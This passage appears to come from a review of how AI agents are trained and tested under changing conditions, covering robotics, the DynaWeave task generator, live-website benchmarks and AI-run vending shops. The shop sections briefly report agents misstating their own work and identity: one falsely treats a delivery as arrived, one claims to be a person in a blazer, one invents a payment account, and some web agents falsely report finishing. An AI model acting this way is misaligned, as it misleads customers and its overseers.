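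Adjusting the simulator failed on the slippery floor because the method estimated the friction as 0.89 when it was 0.25. Dai and colleagues' own method uses about 30 minutes of data from the robot to train a neural network that predicts how the robot will move, then retrains the policy inside that network. On the real robot, the narrowly trained policy failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oily surface.

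Retraining on half an hour of data can prepare a robot for a condition that lasts, but it doesn't help if the floor becomes slippery while the robot is crossing it.

### Adding events to software tasks

Language-model agents can also train on tasks with outside events. DynaWeave, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, automatically adds such events to existing static tasks.

A language model reads the task and proposes events that could plausibly affect it, such as the user changing the request, a room becoming unavailable, or a typhoon warning being issued for a flight's destination. The model then specifies what each event alters, when it happens, and whether the agent receives full notice, a partial clue or no notice. Automatic checks and a separate review reject events that are implausible, impossible to run or irrelevant to the task. When a task has several events, a dependency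 graph keeps them in a sensible order, so that, for example, a service can recover only after it has failed.

DynaWeave can trigger an event in three ways:

- *After an action.* Another guest might book the hotel room just after the agent has checked that it is free.
- *At a set time.* Each tool call advances a simulated clock by a fixed amount. The event happens once the clock reaches the scheduled time.
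- *At random.* An event that is currently possible happens with a set probability at each step.

The grader has to change too, as in the example of the meeting that moves from 15:30 to 16:00. Each revision to the grader applies only if its event happened. Before accepting a new grader, DynaWeave checks that it agrees with the original when the events are switched off. In a stricter check, the grader must reject a solution that ignores the event and accept one that adapts to it. This also tests the event, because if the solution that ignores it still passes, the agent had no need to adapt.

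Yang and colleagues produced 2,095 tasks with 3,414 events in 36 software environments. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, carry out the tasks and collected 2,095 demonstrations that passed the grader. They then trained three smaller Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, to imitate these demonstrations.

The table shows scores, in percent, on CostBench, ToolMaze and Gaia2 before and after this training, which did not include these benchmarks.

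| Measure | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CostBench, tasks completed | 3.0 → 70.3 | 72.4 → 90.8 | 86.8 → 92.4 |
| CostBench, invalid tool calls | 19.8 → 0.2 | 14.0 → 2.5 | 7.1 → 0.0 |
| ToolMaze, success without failures | 42.5 → 53.3 | 57.3 → 65.0 | 64.8 → 66.3 |
| ToolMaze, success with failures | 12.1 → 22.2 | 21.3 → 25.4 | 26.4 → 28.3 |
| Gaia2, Adaptability | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 |

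### Whether the events caused the improvement

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to adjust their plans when something changes. The scores clearly improved, but that may be only because the models became better at using tools.

The largest gain is on CostBench, where the 2B model's completion rate rose from 3.0% to 70.3%. Before training, about one in five of its tool calls was invalid, and afterwards almost none were. Fewer invalid calls can't fully explain the gain, because GPT-4o made them just as often as the untrained model and still completed 90% of the tasks. But a model that completes only 3% of tasks probably lacks some basic skill, which any good demonstrations of tool use might have taught it. A task also counts as completed even if the agent's plan cost more than necessary.

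ToolMaze separates the two explanations better because it includes the same tasks without failures. The 2B model improved by about 11 percentage points without failures and 10 with them, and the 4B model by about 8 and 4. If training had mainly taught the models to recover from failures, their scores should have risen more on the tasks with failures than on those without. The 9B model gained about 2 points in each case, which could be chance with 400 tasks.

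One ToolMaze result looks more like adaptation. When a tool returned an error message once and then worked again, the 2B model's success rate rose from 24.5% to 49.8%, a much larger gain than when no tools failed. But a separate measure of how often it recovered from these errors rose only from 46.7% to 48.8%. The 4B and 9B models made no comparable gain in success rate.

Gaia2's Adaptability tasks test the skill that DynaWeave is meant to teach. The two smaller models scored zero on these tasks before and after training. The tasks may be too hard for models of that size, in which case we can infer little from the scores about what the models learned about change.

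Yang and colleagues don't include the obvious control, a model trained on 2,095 demonstrations of the same tasks with the events switched off. Every training set they compare contains events, so better tool use in general could explain much of the improvement.

They do compare different kinds of event, which gives partial evidence that the events matter. Each row below shows the 4B model after training on 1,048 demonstrations, except the last, which shows it before training.

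| Events in training | CostBench, completed | ToolMaze, no failures | ToolMaze, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 87.1% | 61.8% | 24.1% |
| No changes to the user's request | 50.4% | 61.3% | 22.3% |
| No changes to the environment | 82.7% | 61.0% | 19.1% |
| No outside information | 80.6% | 64.5% | 21.2% |
| Before training | 72.4% | 57.3% | 21.3% |

Removing changes to the environment, such as a service going down, from training lowered the ToolMaze score with failures by 5 points and barely affected the score without failures. We would expect this if the model learned about failures from those events.

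The CostBench results are harder to explain. Without changes to the user's request, training lowered the share of tasks the model completed from 72% to 50%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets also differ in which tasks and environments they cover. Some of the differences in results may therefore be unrelated to the events.

### Comparisons with undisturbed training

Other studies do include a control. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained models by reinforcement learning with and without disturbances, using the same basic learning algorithm for both. In the training with disturbances, user requests could be vague, inconsistent or full of irrelevant detail, and tool results could be missing, incomplete or wrong.

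They tested the models on six sets of tasks with similar disturbances. Averaging the published scores gives the following results:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5 | 27.5 | 32.1 |

Disturbances in training helped both models, and scores rose in all six sets of tasks. But the control shows that ordinary training accounts for about two-thirds of the smaller model's improvement and more than half of the larger one's. DynaWeave uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so the proportions could be different for it.

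Even this control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the disturbances, because Chen and colleagues also introduced them gradually and compared disturbed runs only with each other when calculating what to reinforce.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison. They trained a new model with the code and settings of an existing 3-billion-parameter model, but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with 3,984 altered ones. The alterations included typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. On undisturbed tasks, the two models scored almost the same, with 63.8% for the original and 64.3% for the new one.

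The new model did better than the original when a tool's first response was an error, such as a timeout, even though its training had included no such errors. These errors lowered the original model's accuracy, and the new model recovered about 27% of that loss. The models did equally well without disturbances, so better tool use in general is unlikely to explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the new model had learned to retry more persistently.

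The tasks were short, though, and the test errors were visible in the tool's response. The altered examples also contained their problems from the start. The study shows that untidy training examples can help an agent recover from an unfamiliar error, but it does not show that they teach the agent to notice when its plan has become outdated.

### The costs of training under change

Too much disturbance can hinder learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random while a 3-billion-parameter model trained. Occasional failures had little effect on its final success rate on undisturbed tasks. When 10% of tool calls failed, the model learned more slowly and less steadily. It completed fewer tasks during training, so it received fewer rewards to learn from.

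Chen and colleagues limit this problem by starting with undisturbed tasks. They add more disturbances only when the model's success rate with them is within 5 percentage points of its rate without them, and they always leave at least half of the runs undisturbed.

An agent that keeps learning for a long time can also lose the ability to learn, which is called *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting, where an agent gets worse at old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this loss by training a neural network on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was learning about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

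They then used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change, but did worse and worse after that. An agent could fail this way even if it noticed every change, because its network could no longer learn a new way to walk.

PPO also collapsed when Dohare and colleagues kept the friction constant, so changing friction wasn't the only cause. It improved for about 3 million steps first, but after 20 million the robot was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had stopped responding, and its weights had kept growing. Even in a stationary environment, a learning agent's data keep changing because its behaviour changes.

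Dohare and colleagues tested several remedies. *L2 regularization* pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which stops the weights from growing too large. *Shrink and Perturb* also adds small random changes to the weights. Their own method, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. Combined with slight L2 regularization, it largely preserved the walking robot's ability to learn, whether the friction changed or not.

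The problem doesn't arise for agents that stop learning before they are put to use, such as the robot with rapid motor adaptation and most language models. Those agents can respond to a change only in ways they learned during training.

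## Observations of agents outside the simulator

Real offices, websites and shops change in ways nobody scripted, so watching agents there can show which changes happen and which cause trouble. But researchers usually can't repeat the same task without the change.

### Fetching objects that have moved

One experiment on real robots keeps some of that control. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, in a kitchen, a games room and a meeting room. The researchers rearranged each room in three rounds. Over those rounds they made 10 requests per room, 30 in all, for the robot to pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

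The study compared OK-Robot, an earlier system whose map doesn't change, with DynaMem, which completed 35% of the tasks in Dyna-THOR. DynaMem divides the room into small cubes and records what each occupied cube looked like and when the robot last saw it. If the camera can see straight through a cube that should be occupied, DynaMem deletes the cube. Before giving an object's location, it checks that the object appears in its latest image of that place. If the object doesn't appear, the robot starts exploring. The robot also stops about once a metre to look around, update the map and plan again.

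| Result of the 30 requests | DynaMem | OK-Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 70% | 30% |
| Couldn't get to an object that had moved | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Couldn't get to a goal that had not moved | 10% | 13.3% |

DynaMem's success rate was 40 points higher than OK-Robot's, with a margin of error of about 23 points, so DynaMem was clearly better. Moved objects caused 16 of OK-Robot's failures and two of DynaMem's. That difference of 14 is more than enough to explain DynaMem's 12 extra successes.

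The experiment included no run in which everything stayed in place, so it doesn't measure how much moving the objects lowered either system's score. OK-Robot had completed 58.5% of its tasks in an earlier test in static homes, but that test used different rooms. Although the robots were real, Liu and colleagues moved the objects themselves, so the changes were not spontaneous.

In two New York apartments, DynaMem succeeded in 9 of 17 trials, again with objects that changed place. The robot failed to find the object or confused it with another in only two of the eight failures. In the other six, it parked in a bad position, fumbled the grasp or put the object down wrongly. Once a robot can update its memory, errors in positioning and handling may cause more failures than environmental change does, though 17 trials are too few to settle that.

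### A gap that comes from camera images

A robot can also do much worse in a real home than in a simulator even when nothing in the home has changed. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested three navigation methods on a Stretch robot in six homes it had never seen. Each method had 60 attempts to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed.

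| Method | How it works | Simulator | Real homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Builds a map and explores the nearest unknown area | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | Builds the same map and learns where to look for each object | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | One neural network turns camera images directly into movements | 77% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues blame the end-to-end network's drop on the difference between simulated and real images. A program that labels objects in images, trained in simulation, scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. The other two methods used a labelling program trained on real photographs, and they used a simple overhead map to explore, which looks much the same in simulation and in the real world.

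Environmental change is a poor explanation for the drop, because beds and toilets rarely move and the other two methods did at least as well in the same homes as in simulation. Five of the modular method's six real-world failures came from depth sensor errors, such as an open door appearing closed.

The drop from 77% to 23% also overstates the gap, because the two scores belong to different versions of the network. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all 10 attempts in the one home where Gervet and colleagues compared versions. The version they chose for the six homes had scored 48% in simulation.

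### Weeks in an office and a care home

These trials were short, but a working robot has to keep going after its mistakes and cope with whatever people have done in the meantime. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes robots left to work for weeks in an office in England and a care home in Vienna. The office robot checked fire doors and looked for unusual activity. The care-home robot guided visitors, displayed information and accompanied walking therapy.

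| Deployment | Distance | Operating time | Separate runs | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 27.9 km | 21 days | 18 | 7 days |
| Office, 2014 | 20.6 km | 21 days | 18 | 7 days |
| Care home, 2015 | 23.4 km | 27 days | 5 | 15 days |
| Office, 2015 | 44.3 km | 35 days | 2 | 28 days |

A run ended when the robot couldn't recover or needed an expert. In 2014, most runs ended because the software crashed or froze. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software and four because of other software or hardware faults. Only one ended because of a person, a decorator who switched the robot off. The longest run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

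The robots' surroundings did matter. During the 2015 deployments, they recovered from navigation failures 900 times, which is about 14 times a day or once every 75 metres. Any of these failures could have ended a run, but the robots reversed, tried again or asked someone nearby for help. Hawes and colleagues mention people walking in front of the robot as a cause, but they don't count how many failures this caused. In the office, recoveries clustered near doors and desks, where a robot might get stuck even in an empty building.

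People also helped the robot get unstuck. When something pressed its bumper, a safety switch cut the motors, and the robot had to ask someone to push it clear. A simulator without people therefore leaves out this help as well as the obstacles people create.

Surprisingly, the robots worked out their position using a fixed map, which was good enough because walls don't move and the robots corrected their position whenever they returned to the charger. They treated other things as changeable. They learned how likely they were to get through each stretch of a route at different times of day, and planned around stretches that often caused trouble. The care-home robot also learned when and where people tended to use its screen. The average number of interactions per day rose, but there was no control group.

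Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that their running times don't measure how well the robots did their jobs. Reports on newer household robots often emphasize task performance rather than running time. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), from the company Astribot, presents selected examples, such as packing a backpack, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

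### Live websites

Websites are easier to study than homes because an agent can visit hundreds of them. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, and people judged the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% for some agents on an older test, WebVoyager.

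It is tempting to read this as the gap between a frozen test and the changing web, but WebVoyager uses live websites too. Xue and colleagues give other reasons for the gap:

- WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result completed 51% of a sample of them, but only 22% of a sample from the new test.
- WebVoyager covered only 15 websites.
- Its automatic grader often accepted an agent's false report that it had finished.

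The errors don't suggest environmental change either. About 58% of Operator's failures involved filters or sorting, such as choosing the wrong price range, and another 20% were navigation errors. Unexpected pop-up windows made some failed attempts longer. But Xue and colleagues have no separate category for pages that changed during a task, so their results don't show how often that happened.

Their best evidence about change comes from preparing the test. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on saved web pages, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. If all 650 tasks had worked at first, about 27% would have gone out of date each year. The true rate is probably lower because some tasks may have been faulty from the start, but the figure gives a rough estimate of how often real websites change.

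Xue and colleagues then left out the broken tasks and the websites that block automated visitors, and they promise to replace any task that stops working. This is sensible if the aim is to compare agents fairly, but it also removes some of the changes that a real user's agent would face.

Progress is also hard to track on a live test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the same benchmark later that year and got a best score of 42.3% with GPT-5. The lower score doesn't mean agents got worse, since the software connecting the models to the browser was different and the websites may have changed in between. All these agents are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

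### A simulated shop and a real one

Small shops allow the most direct comparison of a simulation with a real business, because the same company helped set up both. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe a simulated vending-machine business from their company, Andon Labs. A language model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about their products.

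The simulator uses a formula to model customers. Each product has a normal price and a normal level of sales. The program adjusts sales for the agent's price, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. For example, if a product's price elasticity is −2, charging 10% more than the normal price cuts sales by about 20%.

This shop is dynamic but stationary: deliveries arrive and customers buy things while the agent waits, but the formula never changes.

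Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, though it sold nothing in its worst run. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. Even a scheduled event in this simple simulation could cause the agent to fail. In one failed run, the agent treated a delivery as complete when it hadn't arrived, couldn't stock the machine, decided to close the business and eventually tried to contact the FBI.

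Anthropic, which develops Claude, worked with Andon Labs to have an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) covers about a month, during which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop and lost money. A follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase that used newer models and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who could message the agent.

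| Phase | What happened | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| One | An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted metal cubes too | Bought many cubes and sold them for less than they cost |
| One | Customers asked for discounts | Gave them, announced that it would stop, and started again within days |
| One | A customer pointed out that a nearby fridge had free Coke Zero | Kept charging $3 for it |
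| One | Someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15 | Promised to keep the request in mind |
| Two | An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January | Was ready to agree, until a colleague mentioned a 1958 law against such contracts |
| Two | An employee reported shoplifting | Tried to hire that employee as a guard for less than the minimum wage |
| Two | An employee claimed, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a certain name for the shop's AI chief executive | Believed it, and ended up announcing that a member of staff was now chief executive |

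The customer formula in Vending-Bench cannot produce any of these events. Its customers never ask for discounts, so an agent that would give one to anyone who asked would get the same score as an agent that would always refuse, even though giving discounts lost money in the real shop.

Many of the changes were also *active*, in Khetarpal and colleagues' sense, because the agent's own behaviour helped cause them. Customers who got one discount had a reason to ask for another. Adding random events to the simulation wouldn't reproduce this, because the simulated customers would have to notice and exploit the agent's weaknesses.

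Some of the problems in the real shop came from the agent itself. In phase one, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and at one point it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. The real shop was also partly simulated, since in phase one Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the agent's emails never left the experiment.

In phase two, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools. For instance, the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic thinks these checks were among the most useful changes, whereas the AI chief executive may have done more harm than good. But customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts and were making fewer demands, so the improvement doesn't show how much better the agent had become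 at dealing with difficult customers.

*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes a wider set of real machines that did less well. The seven machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The machines stood in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where people usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. Andon Labs accepts that this makes the test less realistic. An ordinary shop would probably face fewer tricks and more everyday problems.

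Two news stories from the first weeks of Andon Market, a real shop, fit that guess, though they are only anecdotal evidence. The shop opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with an AI manager, $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Axios reported in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that human employees greet customers and restock the shelves.

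According to Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers and late or failed deliveries. Adding events to simulators may be the best use of observations from real shops, because designers can learn from a single shop about an event they hadn't thought of, even though they can't learn how often it happens elsewhere. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several simulated online shops and supermarkets built by other researchers.

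### Whether simulator scores predict real performance

No study seems to have scored the same agents in a static simulator, a dynamic simulator and a real place. A developer who can run only one kind of test would need that comparison to know which simulator better predicts how an agent will do in the real world.

Gervet and colleagues compared four versions of their end-to-end network in a static simulator and in one real home. The versions scored 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% in simulation, and 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% in the home, so the ranking in simulation was almost the exact reverse of the ranking in the home. The simulator's images caused this reversal, and a dynamic simulator with the same images would probably have produced it too. Adding events to a simulator therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions.

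They also report correlations of 0.2 to 0.7 between the results of individual attempts in the real home and those in a simulated copy of it. These figures are hard to interpret because two of them are for versions that failed every real attempt, and the correlation the paper describes can't be calculated when every result is the same.

Liu and colleagues recorded nine places in which objects moved, then tested whether DynaMem could locate an object, without having a robot fetch it. One method of searching DynaMem's memory scored 70.6% and another 67.3%. Liu and colleagues say the two methods ranked in the same order on the real robot, but both completed 70% of the real requests. They didn't run a static version of the recorded test, and two versions of one system are too few to show whether a test ranks systems correctly.

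Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money running a simulated shop, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running a real one in an office. The models, tools and customers all differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether unexpected changes in the environment caused the loss.

A proper study would need many agents. Suppose ten agents' simulator scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their real scores, the average Xiao and colleagues found for still images. With so few agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.91. Thirty agents would narrow the range to 0.39 to 0.82. Testing thirty agents would take 450 hours of robot time at 15 minutes per attempt and 60 attempts per agent, as in Gervet and colleagues' study.
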